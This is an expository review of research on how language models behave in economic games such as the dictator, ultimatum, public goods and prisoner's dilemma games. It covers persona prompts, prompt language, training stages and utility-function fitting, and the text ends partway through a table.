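Models from 2024 almost always followed an instruction to be selfish in a public goods game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) had groups of three play ten rounds, in which each player either kept 10 points or put them in a shared pot. When told to be selfish, Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2 percent of the time, Mistral Large about 1 percent and GPT-4o never. Proposers told to be greedy in Yadav and colleagues' bargaining games followed that instruction just as closely in their opening offers.

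Newer models sometimes do the opposite of what the instruction suggests. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) told five models either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" before a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player chose A or B and received a penalty, which the prompt described as the result of a criminal interrogation.

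| Own choice | Penalty if the other chooses A | Penalty if the other chooses B |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2 |

A is the selfish choice and B is the cooperative one. Han and colleagues also multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. This doesn't change the incentives, so a player who cares only about the penalties should play the same way at every scale.

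The next table shows how many percentage points more often each model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. A negative number means the "selfish" players cooperated more.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Some penalties above 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
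| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

No model followed the instruction when the penalties were small, and only Claude and Gemini followed it when they were larger. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how models represent small numbers and differences in post-training, but their study design can't separate these causes.

Another possible explanation is that a model mistakes the penalties for rewards. Choosing B instead of A would then earn a player 10 instead of 6 if the other player chose A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other chose B, so B would be the selfish choice. A would be the cooperative choice, because two players would get 6 each if both chose A but only 2 each if both chose B. A model that made this mistake would choose B when told to be selfish, and the researchers would record that as cooperation.

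The mistake would be easy to make in Arabic and Chinese, where the prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximize its reward. But such a mistake wouldn't explain why small numbers made the reversal more common. Han and colleagues checked that they had scored the choices correctly, but not that the models understood the game. A researcher could test this by asking each model whether it would rather receive 2 or 10, and then repeating the game with rewards instead of penalties. Until then, the reversal is weak evidence about how these models interpret selfishness.

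### Telling the model who it is

*Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) had ten models play the dictator game 10,000 times each. Every run used a random American profile with nine demographic traits, such as age, gender, education, income and occupation, and one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Ma also varied the sum, whether the dictator could take money, and whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards. He later added DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model from 2025.

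For each model, Ma estimated how every trait changed the share given and compared the direction of the effect with the results of human studies. He judged those studies clear enough to predict a direction for eight identity traits and four features of the situation. The table shows how many effects were statistically significant and in the expected direction.

| Model | Identity traits (of 8) | Features of the situation (of 4) |
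|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2 |

Across all eleven models, 43 percent of the identity effects went in the same direction as in humans, compared with 68 percent of the effects of the situation. For example, nine models gave more to a stranger they would meet later, but none reproduced the expected effect of age.

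GPT-4o played enough games that even a modest effect of gender or education should have been visible. After Ma excluded answers with wrong arithmetic, 9,561 games remained for GPT-4o, compared with only 535 for the smallest Qwen model. Ma suggests that GPT-4o may ignore these traits because its developers trained it to avoid stereotypes. Ignoring them may be desirable in an assistant, but it makes the model a poor stand-in for a varied population.

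Some traits had opposite effects in different models. Personas with higher household incomes gave more in five models and less in Qwen2.5 72B. Someone simulating how rich and poor donors respond to a charity appeal could therefore reach opposite conclusions by switching models.

Ma concludes that assigning a human identity doesn't reliably produce human-like choices. The evidence supports this for the models as a group, but it is less clear for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1-70B, which matched people on ten of the twelve factors. The comparison covers only the direction of each effect, so a model in which education raised gifts by 1 percent of the sum would count as matching people on that factor even if the effect among people were ten times as large. Most models' gifts also still clustered at nothing and half the sum, so the profiles didn't reproduce the spread of human choices.

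### Partisan identity with longer backstories

Ma's results may have been mixed partly because a list of traits contains too little information about a person. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave base models much longer identities. They wanted to reproduce the finding from American experiments that people give and send more money to members of their own party.

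1. They asked a base model interview questions about its life, and it continued the text as an invented person. The answers became that person's backstory.
2. A post-trained model helped them remove answers that didn't read like a plausible interview.
3. They asked each invented person about party, age and other traits, then matched each real participant with the most similar invented one.
4. They added a question and answer giving the year of the original experiment and presented the instructions that the human participants had read.

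The table shows how many more dollars players gave or sent to a member of their own party than to a member of the other party. The model is Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters.

| Game and year | Democrats: people | Democrats: model | Republicans: people | Republicans: model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dictator, 2014 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Dictator, 2019 | 2.46 | 2.16 | 2.33 | 2.60 |
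| Trust, 2015 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| Trust, 2019 | 2.11 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 2.00 |

The model reproduced the direction and approximate size of the gaps. Backstories clearly helped in two larger models. Across the same eight gaps, Mixtral 8x22B missed the human figure by an average of 12 cents with a backstory and 46 cents with a list of questions and answers about its traits. Qwen2.5 72B missed by 18 and 64 cents, respectively.

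The simulated players can reproduce the gap without giving the same amounts as people. In the 2014 dictator game, they gave about 70 cents more on average. The results also depend on the details of the method. Without the year and the consistency checks, the average gap in that game was 33 cents, compared with 67 cents among people. Adding only the year reduced it to 14 cents, while adding both raised it to 72. Moon and colleagues already had the human results when they compared these versions, so a fairer test would be to predict the results of an experiment that nobody has run yet.

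Moon and colleagues also used the simulation to ask why the gap among human participants was so much larger in 2019 than in 2014. The 2019 researchers had suggested that Americans had become more partisan. But the two dictator experiments also used different instructions and recruited different participants, so Moon and colleagues simulated all eight combinations of year, instructions and participants. Changing the instructions raised the simulated gap by $1.18 on average, changing the year raised it by 40 cents, and changing the participants made almost no difference.

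The later instructions ended with a reminder of the other player's party in bold type, which probably drew attention to it. This is a useful hypothesis about the human experiments, but only new experiments with people can confirm it. The result also means that when researchers assign identities to models, the size of a "partisan effect" depends on how prominently the prompt mentions the party.

### Telling an accurate difference from a stereotype

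A stereotype can be accurate about the average difference between two groups and still be wrong about most of the people in them. Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A and 50 of 100 in group B give $50, and everyone else gives nothing. The averages are $30 and $25. If you pick one person from each group at random, the person from A gives more 30 percent of the time, the person from B gives more 20 percent of the time, and they give the same amount half the time.

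Suppose a model gives $30 whenever it plays a member of A and $25 whenever it plays a member of B. Both averages are correct, but every simulated member of A gives more than every simulated member of B, whereas the real groups overlap. To detect this, researchers have to compare the spread within each group, as well as the averages, with data from people who played the same game.

How accurate a simulated gap looks can also depend on whether it is measured in dollars or percentages. In Parshakov and colleagues' study, models gave 61 cents more when they played women than when they played men, which is fairly close to the 78-cent gap in the human experiment. But the simulated women gave only 17 percent more than the simulated men, while the human women gave almost twice as much as the human men.

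It also helps to vary how the model learns about the identity. One prompt can state the party directly, another can mention it early in a long backstory, and a third can omit it but keep the other details. If the gap appears only when the label comes right before the decision, the model is probably reacting to the label. The gap could still be accurate, because people react to reminders too. The human experiment therefore has to vary the reminder in the same way.

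The most informative cases are groups whose behavior differs from their reputation. If a group has a reputation for sharing but shares little in experiments, a model that relies on the reputation will predict generous gifts. Experiments in small-scale societies provide such a case.

### Simulating six small-scale societies

Most participants in economic games come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) tried to simulate people from six non-WEIRD societies with GPT-3.5. For each society, a program searched the web for a description of the group, and a language model turned the results into a profile of its economy, customs and values. The researchers then used the system prompt to instruct GPT-3.5 to answer as a typical member.

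The simulated players answered yes or no to every split from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10, and the researchers repeated each task 100 times. Field data from the ultimatum game exist for five of the six societies. The figures below come from *In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Henrich and colleagues (2001).

| Society | Average offer (%) | Offers rejected (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aché, Paraguay | 51 | 0 |
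| Orma, Kenya | 44 | 4 |
| Hadza, Tanzania, large camp | 40 | 19 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37 | 0 |
| Hadza, Tanzania, small camps | 27 | 28 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26 | 5 |

The simulated Machiguenga and Tsimané were more self-interested than the simulated Aché, as in the field data. None of the simulated groups behaved like purely selfish players. The sixth society, the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil, had no field results to compare with. Its simulated members came closest to selfish play as dictators and proposers but often rejected low offers as responders.

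The agreement between the simulated and real groups is only qualitative. A player who says yes to giving 10, 20 and 30 percent hasn't shown which she would choose, so the answers don't translate directly into an average offer. González Bonorino and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the societies in both games, so the profiles did change GPT-3.5's answers, but inaccurate profiles could have done that too.

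The contrast between the Aché and the Machiguenga is also a fairly easy test, because the study describes the Aché as sharing their catch equally and the Machiguenga as cooperating mainly within the family. A model could get the order right by acting out those descriptions, without knowing how either group plays.

The Hadza are a harder test. The study describes them as hunter-gatherers with a strong sharing ethic, but in the small camps they offered only 27 percent on average and rejected more than a quarter of offers. A model that acted on the description alone would offer too much. The Aché and the Tsimané rejected no offers, even though their average offers differed by 14 percentage points. A model that treats each society as more or less selfish overall would have trouble reproducing both the offers and the rejection rates in the table.

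González Bonorino and colleagues recommend the method for preparing fieldwork and don't want it to replace human participants. This limit is reasonable because nobody can tell yet whether the simulation of the Yanomami is right.

### Bargaining in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku in three bargaining games. One was an ultimatum game in which the players could exchange several messages before agreeing on how to divide about 100 units. Every model played every other model in both roles, which gave 360 ultimatum games per language.

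| Language | First offer | Acceptance rate (%) | Received by both players together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1 | 98.3 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3 | 96.4 |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4 | 93.9 |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7 | 96.7 |

First offers were about 5 units lower in Punjabi than in English. Acceptance rates were significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi, and games in all three Indian languages took longer. But players together still received at least 94 units on average, so the share of games that ended in a deal must have been higher than the acceptance rates. Perhaps the first player sometimes accepted a counteroffer, which these rates don't include.

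The rules were in English in every condition. To change the language of a game, Sinha and colleagues added an instruction in English to speak and bargain only in another language, such as Hindi. The English games had no such instruction. This instruction may also suggest a nationality, in which case the experiment partly tests the effect of an assigned identity. A better baseline would tell the model to speak and bargain only in English.

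Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with two rewordings of the instruction and with a version written in the target language. First offers in Punjabi remained the lowest, at 37 to 41 units compared with 41 to 46 in the other languages, so one odd phrase is unlikely to have caused the result. The suggestion of nationality could still explain it, because all the versions share that suggestion.

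The language effects also depended on the game, so Punjabi didn't make these models worse or less generous bargainers in general. When the models traded two kinds of resources, they exchanged about 19 units in the Indian languages and 16 in English, with no significant difference in payoffs. When they haggled over a price, the language didn't significantly change who got the better deal.

### Translating the whole prompt

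Huynh and colleagues gave models the rules of a public goods game in English and in Vietnamese. Cooperation usually started higher in English and declined gradually, while in Vietnamese it often fell steeply in the early rounds. The difference was largest for GPT-4o with a cooperative persona. Mistral Large cooperated about equally in both languages.

They argue that the difference is real because it persists in averages over several runs. But each condition had only six to ten runs, and averaging reduces chance differences without removing them. In a repeated game, one early refusal to contribute can also lower cooperation for the rest of the run, so its ten rounds are not independent observations.

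In both languages, the models sensibly cooperated more when the multiplier was higher. A player who contributes 10 points gets back 3.67 of them with a multiplier of 1.1 and 9.67 with a multiplier of 2.9, so a higher multiplier means she loses less by contributing. The models prompted in Vietnamese evidently still understood at least part of the game.

The same study's prisoner's dilemma showed a clearer sign of misunderstanding. When the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were very small, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to try to make its own penalties as large as possible. A researcher who looked only at the cooperation rate might have attributed the result to Vietnamese culture.

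Han and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, used far more data, with 2,000 games in each of five languages. The most cooperative language differed from model to model. Multiplying the penalties changed cooperation by different amounts in different languages, with the largest effect in English for four of the five models. Averaged over the languages, Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent depending on the scale of the penalties, while Claude's stayed between 37 and 45 percent. A ranking of languages at one scale may therefore not hold at another.

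Han and colleagues warn that these comparisons mix the effect of language with the effect of wording. The Arabic and Chinese prompts mistakenly included an instruction to maximize a reward, so the researchers treat the five versions as five different prompts. The scale effects within each language are still informative, since only the numbers changed. But if a model cooperates less in Arabic than in French, the cause may be the mistaken instruction rather than the language.

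### Separating language from wording

With one prompt per language, no number of runs can separate the two. The researcher needs several prompts in each language and a way to check the translations. For English and Vietnamese, the procedure could look like this:

1. Write ten versions of the rules, five in English and five in Vietnamese, so that neither language is always the translated one.
2. Have one translator put each version into the other language, and have a second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translate it back.
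3. Run the original, the translation and the back-translation with the same numbers and answer format.
4. In separate requests and in each language, ask what both players would earn from a given pair of choices.

Researchers usually check a back-translation for errors, but they can also give it to the model. The table shows the average contributions, in percent, that an invented experiment might produce for the versions first written in English.

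| Version | If language matters | If wording matters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original English | 45 | 45 |
| Vietnamese translation | 35 | 35 |
| English back-translation | 45 | 35 |

If the prompt translated back into English gives the same result as the original, the difference is more likely to come from the use of Vietnamese than from a change in meaning. If it gives the same result as the Vietnamese prompt, translation changed the meaning in some way, and that change remains in the back-translated English.

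To estimate a language effect, the researcher subtracts the English average from the Vietnamese average for each of the ten pairs. Suppose the mean difference is −8 percentage points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10 ÷ √10, or about 3.2 points, so chance variation between wordings probably doesn't explain the result. With a single pair, a difference of −8 would be well within the usual variation.

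Back-translation misses some differences. Vietnamese speakers choose their words for "I" and "you" partly by age and relationship, and Hindi has several forms of "you" that differ in politeness. A translator has to pick one, and that choice is lost when the text is translated back into English. The choice may still affect how a model plays, because many of the models Ma tested gave more to a friend than to a stranger. The Vietnamese versions should therefore use several suitable forms of address.

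A researcher can separate the effects of language and nationality by testing every combination of the two. The model plays in English and in Vietnamese, and in each language the prompt says that the player is American, says that the player is Vietnamese or gives no nationality. If stating a nationality changes the model's choices equally in both languages, nationality has an effect that doesn't depend on the language. If the model contributes less in Vietnamese even when the prompt says that the player is American, it is less likely that contributions fall because the model infers a nationality from the language.

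Even if prompt language alone changes a model's behavior, the change doesn't necessarily reflect a cultural difference. Testing whether it does requires Vietnamese and English speakers to play the same game under the same rules. If the Vietnamese speakers contribute as much as the English speakers, a model that contributes less in Vietnamese is not reproducing a difference between the two groups.

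## Finding which stage of training produces the behaviour

Changing the prompt shows what affects a model's choices, but not how the model came to make them. A common explanation for generous choices is preference training, in which developers reward the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Araujo and Uhlig, for example, first suggested it as the reason for the largest offers in the ultimatum game. Comparing models from different developers, or different versions of a model, can't settle the question because the models differ in size, data and training at once.

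The only clean design compares checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. The researcher gives identical games to the base model, the copy trained on example answers, and the copy then trained on preferences or rewards. If the three give $20, $45 and $50 out of $100, most of the change came with the example answers. This design can't show what preference training would do on its own, because that training starts from the copy already trained on examples. It also depends on developers publishing the earlier copies, so the evidence comes from models that anyone can download.

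### Getting a base model to play

Because a base model only continues text, the researcher writes the beginning of a document in which the choice has to come next:

> Each participant received $100 and could give any part of it to another participant, whom they never met. Answer form of participant 14: {"dollars_given":

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) ended their prompts with an unfinished form for the model to complete with a decision, and read the probabilities of the possible decisions directly. If a model assigns 0.54 to "accept" and 0.36 to "reject", its predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.6. They excluded a pair of models from a game if either one put less than 80 percent of its probability on valid decisions. In base models, that share fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent when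 the prompts had looser endings.

Post-trained models usually receive prompts with markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. If the researcher uses these markers for one model and plain text for the other, a difference in their behaviour could come from the format, so it's best to test both models in both formats.

A base model's answer is also harder to describe as its own choice, because in the example above the model is predicting what participant 14 wrote. This raises the question of which stage of training produces the model that predicts people best.

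### Predicting people before and after post-training

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families on 10,050 decisions by people in games with several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller described a good or bad product and a buyer decided whether to buy it. The other games were a price negotiation, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated coordination game. The people all played against language models or strategies taken from one, though nobody told them this for certain.

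For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between its predicted probabilities and people's choices, coded as 1 for accepting, buying or cooperating and 0 for anything else. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. The researchers also tested the models on single-round games and on choices between lotteries.

| Task | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---:|---:|
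| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| One-round two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the four families of repeated games, base models won about five times as many comparisons as post-trained models, even when both received prompts in the same format, whether plain text or the post-trained model's own. In bargaining games, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

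Shapira and colleagues explain this by a "normative bias". On their account, post-training moves a model toward conduct that people approve of, while people in long games also bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. They draw on a standard result about preference training that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ *β*)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and a smaller *β* lets the model move further from where it started. Suppose a model splits money equally with probability 0.6 and keeps everything with probability 0.4. If raters score the equal split 1 point higher and *β* is 0.5, the weight of the equal split grows by a factor of about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.92. If raters instead score keeping everything 1 point higher, the probability of keeping everything rises to 0.83. Preference training therefore makes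 common answers more common when raters like them, but the formula alone doesn't predict whether the model will be generous.

"Normative" here can also mean two things, giving the textbook answer from game theory or being kind. In the one-round games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means not cooperating, which raters would be unlikely to call considerate. The one-round results therefore fit a shift toward textbook answers better than a shift toward kindness.

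Base models may do well in later rounds for a simpler reason. Pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns, and a record of nine rounds shows how a particular person tends to play. Removing that person's earlier moves from the record would test this explanation.

The scoring also doesn't measure the level of generosity. A model that overestimates every chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points gets the same correlation as an accurate one. The study can't separate the effects of training on example answers from those of preference training, because its "post-trained" label covers both.

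### Cooperation at three stages of training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) separated the stages of training. It tested 21 checkpoints with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, three from each of seven model families. Copies of each checkpoint played 200 rounds together and saw a record of either the last two or the last forty rounds. The prompt put the chance of another round at 99 percent. Every model, including the base models, wrote a reason before choosing.

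Six of the seven games offered two choices, one of them cooperative:

- a public goods game;
- a shared resource that players could harvest lightly or heavily;
- a donation game, in which a player pays to give points to the others;
- a volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone;
- a project that succeeds only if enough players join;
- a trust game with two trustees.

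The seventh was the traveler's dilemma, where two players each claim a sum and the lower claim earns a bonus.

On average, models cooperated less in the six games when they saw forty rounds instead of two. The drop was 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 points after training on example answers and 10.9 points after the final stage. Cooperation fell in all seven model families at both later stages, but in only two of the base models. In six of the families, it fell more at both later stages than in the base model. In the seventh, InternLM2, it fell most in the base model.

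Most of the change thus appeared at the stage that trains on example answers. The further 2.8 points at the final stage could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that post-trained copies withdraw when others don't cooperate and are slow to resume, so each refusal leads to more refusals. A longer record also keeps each refusal visible for more rounds.

With forty rounds visible, base models cooperated more on average than models from either later stage in each of the six games. In the public goods game, the averages were 58 percent for base models and 38 and 37 percent for the two later stages. Results differed greatly between model families, as the next table shows. Its figures are averages over four levels of return per contribution.

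| Family | Base (%) | After example answers (%) | After preferences or rewards (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolLM2 | 100 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99 | 36 | 4 |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1) | 98 | 38 | 30 |
| Zephyr (from Mistral) | 48 | 54 | 89 |
| InternLM2 | 37 | 39 | 46 |
| Nemotron-Cascade (from Qwen3) | 16 | 53 | 41 |
| OLMo 3 | 10 | 7 | 13 |

The first three base models contributed almost every time, whatever the return. They may have been repeating the answer that already filled their record, so their contributions aren't good evidence of a cooperative disposition. Without these three model families, average contributions *rise* from 28 percent in the base models to 47 percent at the final stage.

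Cooperation fell more widely in the shared resource game, where the final-stage model showed less restraint than the base model in all seven families. In the traveler's dilemma, post-trained models made higher claims on average, which is more cooperative because both players earn more when both claim high amounts. The effect of post-training on cooperation therefore depends on both the game and the model family.

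Post-training also made models more responsive to payoffs. When each player's return on a contributed point fell from 0.8 to 0.4, contributions dropped by about 3 percentage points in base models and by about 10 at both later stages. Some of the lost cooperation may therefore come from a better grasp of the incentives.

### Training on descriptions of AI users

Researchers can also train a model themselves and see how its behaviour changes. Kumar and colleagues, whose trust games showed that forecasts and transfers can diverge, did this with text that contained no games. They started from Qwen3-32B, which was already post-trained, and had another model write matching sets of news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents. The sets described the same 1,625 situations and differed mainly in whether people used AI to help others, exploit others, advance their own goals or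 just finish a task. Each set contained more than 12,000 training documents, and they ran the training three times per set.

When the copies had no record of the other player, those trained on helpful users expected more money back than those trained on exploitative users, and the gap was largest when the other player was an AI user. Those trained on helpful users also sent more to strangers and AI users. The next table shows how much of $10 each kind of copy sent after seeing a record of earlier exchanges.

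| Who decides the return, and the record | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person, ten generous exchanges | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Person, three exploitative exchanges | $0 | $0 |
| Person, ten exploitative exchanges | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, ten generous exchanges | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Random device, ten exploitative exchanges | $5.40 | $7.19 |

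Several results were unexpected. The copies trained on helpful users sent nothing after three bad exchanges but $4.30 after ten, even though the ten included the same three. With a random device that paid badly, the copies trained on exploitative users sent more than the others. This reversal didn't appear in the second model, OLMo 3.1 32B.

Both kinds of Qwen copy also sent more to strangers than the original model did. Something common to both, perhaps the extra training itself, must have raised transfers. Comparing the copies only with the original model would have wrongly suggested that reading about exploitative users makes a model more trusting. The matched sets avoid this mistake because they differ only in the motives they describe. In OLMo, the original model's transfers fell between those of the two trained versions, as expected.

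Training on helpful users didn't reliably improve cooperation either. In a simulated fishery, five agents shared a lake whose remaining fish doubled each month, up to a limit. Groups of five original Qwen agents sustained the fishery for twelve months in all five runs. Groups trained on helpful users did so in 6 of 15 runs, and groups trained on exploitative users in none. When one agent trained on exploitative users was placed with four original agents, none of the 15 groups lasted the year. Some trained agents still produced badly formatted answers in this game, so the results for the helpful groups may partly reflect damage from the training.

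A model can pick up beliefs about users from a small part of its training text, without anyone rewarding its choices in a game. When documents describing users as exploitative made up 1 percent of the training text, the models endorsed that view 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on ordinary web text alone. The models sent strangers $4.38 when these documents made up 1 percent of the text, and $3.51 when they made up all of it.

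### Training on selfish and Kantian choices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of the August 2024 release of GPT-4o directly on choices. The selfish version learned to maximize its own expected payoff. The Kantian version learned to weigh its own expected payoff equally with the payoff it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

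Each version learned from only 400 examples, all from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each example listed the payoffs, showed the calculation and ended with the best choice for that kind of player. The researchers mostly picked payoffs for which other motives, such as altruism, would have led to a different choice.

They then tested both versions on this game and on two-choice versions of the trust and ultimatum games, which were not in the training examples. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

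| Choice (%) | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Kantian version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cooperates as first player | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Trustor sends the money | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trustee returns money | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Proposer offers an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Responder accepts an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

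The training completely changed one choice. As the second player in the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish version always took the higher payoff, where GPT-4o had almost always cooperated. Simply describing GPT-4o as self-interested in the system prompt had left its cooperation high. (A blunter instruction to be selfish did work in Huynh and colleagues' public goods game.)

The selfish version did much worse as the first player. It cooperated every time, even when its own stated expectations implied that defecting would earn more. In one case, mutual cooperation earned each player 45 points. Based on the probabilities of cooperation it had stated, cooperating would earn about 28 points on average and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many examples in which cooperating first was correct.

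Its selfishness also did not carry over to the other games. As a trustee, it returned money more than half the time. As a responder, it always rejected an offer of 15 points, even though it would get only 10 by rejecting. GPT-4o without the training had accepted that offer 54 percent of the time.

The Kantian version came closer to its target in the game it had learned. With five of the six sets of payoffs, it cooperated in every run after the other player cooperated. With the sixth, it did so in 32 percent of runs. In that set, each player received 45 if both cooperated, but the two averaged 50 if only one did. A Kantian player should therefore cooperate less often there, so the version had learned more than a habit of cooperating.

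Training on four hundred examples was enough to reverse the model's choice in a familiar situation, but not to make it play with consistent aims. Because Lu and colleagues trained only with examples, their result also shows that developers can change how a model treats other players without preference training. They started from a finished chatbot, so the experiment can't show which stage of training originally made GPT-4o so cooperative.

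### Does preference training make models generous?

The best evidence that the final stage of training increases generosity comes from the one-round games in *COOPSHIFT*. Models that had completed this stage contributed an average of 8.6 percentage points more to the public good than copies trained only on examples. In repeated play, they contributed 0.8 points less. A study using only one-round games would therefore have overestimated how generous the models are with partners who respond.

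The one-round donation game is closer to a dictator game, because the player pays to benefit others and gets nothing back. In the donation game, the final training stage lowered cooperation by 1.7 points on average, but the effect varied too much between model families to show a clear direction.

Results also differ between families in the repeated public goods game. In six of the seven, the final stage used people's preferences or a similar signal (DeepSeekMath's final stage rewarded solutions to mathematical problems). Contributions rose in three of these six, including Zephyr (from 54 to 89 percent), and fell in the other three, including Nemotron-Cascade (from 53 to 41 percent). A test of Zephyr alone would appear to strongly support the claim, while a test of Nemotron-Cascade alone would appear to be evidence against it.

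Post-training doesn't guarantee generosity either. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini are post-trained, yet they almost never cooperated in the games that Lu and colleagues used. The behaviour that training rewards probably matters more than whether training included a preference stage. Raters mostly compare answers to ordinary requests, so a model may never have been rewarded for giving money away, and its gifts could be a side effect of learning to sound considerate.

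The claim may still be true of large commercial chatbots. Their developers don't usually publish the base models, and results from models with at most 8 billion parameters may not carry over. None of these four studies had a base model play a dictator game, so the most direct test is missing even for small models. That test would use model families whose base models respond to payoffs, and would have each checkpoint play two versions of the game, one with an ordinary gift and one where the gift is tripled before it reaches the recipient. If preference training makes models generous, gifts should rise at the final stage in most families, and tripling the gift should change how much the models give.

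## Fitting a utility function and checking it across games

A utility function assigns a value to every pair of payoffs, using parameters for the weight given to the other player's money. It can predict choices that an average gift can't, because the average describes one game with one set of payoffs. For a model that gives $50 out of $100, a utility function can predict how much it would give if each dollar tripled on the way to the recipient, and which offers it would reject. The researcher estimates the parameters from one set of choices and tests them on another. If the predictions fail, either the model has no stable preference of that kind or the formula is wrong.

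### What two choices reveal

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed the best-known formula, which expresses inequality aversion with two parameters:

utility = own payoff − *α* × (how far the player is behind) − *β* × (how far the player is ahead)

At least one of the two distances is always zero. The parameter *α* measures aversion to being behind, which economists often call envy, and *β* measures aversion to being ahead, or guilt. Both parameters are zero for a selfish player.

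Suppose a responder rejects an offer of $20 out of $100. Accepting would have left her $60 behind the proposer, with a utility of 20 − 60*α*. Rejecting gives both players nothing, so its utility is 0. She prefers to reject only if 20 − 60*α* is negative, so *α* must be greater than 1/3.

Now suppose a dictator gives *g* out of $100, up to half. She is ahead by 100 − 2*g*, so

utility = (100 − *g*) − *β* × (100 − 2*g*)

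Each dollar she gives costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $2, which changes her utility by 2*β* − 1. She gives half only if this change is not negative, so *β* must be at least 1/2.

Both results are bounds. A dictator with a *β* of 0.6 and one with a *β* of 5 both give $50, so repeating the same game can't distinguish them, but changing the price of giving can. If the recipient gets *m* dollars for each dollar given, giving one dollar narrows the gap between their payoffs by 1 + *m* dollars, and the dictator equalizes the payoffs if *β* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *m*). A model that equalizes payoffs in the ordinary game but keeps everything when the recipient gets only half of each gift has a *β* between 1/2 and 2/3.

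The formula also rules out some choices. Once the payoffs are equal, giving away another dollar costs the dictator a dollar and puts her behind, so she never gives more than half. The lowest offer an inequality-averse responder accepts is 100*α* ÷ (1 + 2*α*) dollars, which is below $50 for any *α*, so a proposer has no reason to offer more than half either. Two of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested offered more than 60 percent on average. Inequality aversion can't explain those offers, unless the models badly misjudged the responder.

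### When the price of giving varies

Charness and Rabin (2002) used a more flexible formula:

utility = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × other's payoff

The weight *w* takes one value when the player is ahead and another when she is behind. The Fehr–Schmidt formula is the special case in which *w* equals *β* when she is ahead and −*α* when she is behind. A Fehr–Schmidt player therefore never gives up money to help someone who already has more. A Charness–Rabin player may do so if she cares about the total payoff. For example, if she is behind and can pay $10 to raise the other player's payoff by $40, she does so when *w* is greater than 0.2.

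Estimating such weights requires choices under several exchange rates between the dictator's payoff and the recipient's. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes dictator games run by Andreoni and Miller, in which the dictator divided tokens that were worth more to her in some versions and more to the recipient in others.

Before fitting a particular formula, a researcher can check whether the choices fit any stable utility function at all. In this invented example they don't:

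| Task | Sum to divide | Player keeps | Recipient gets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
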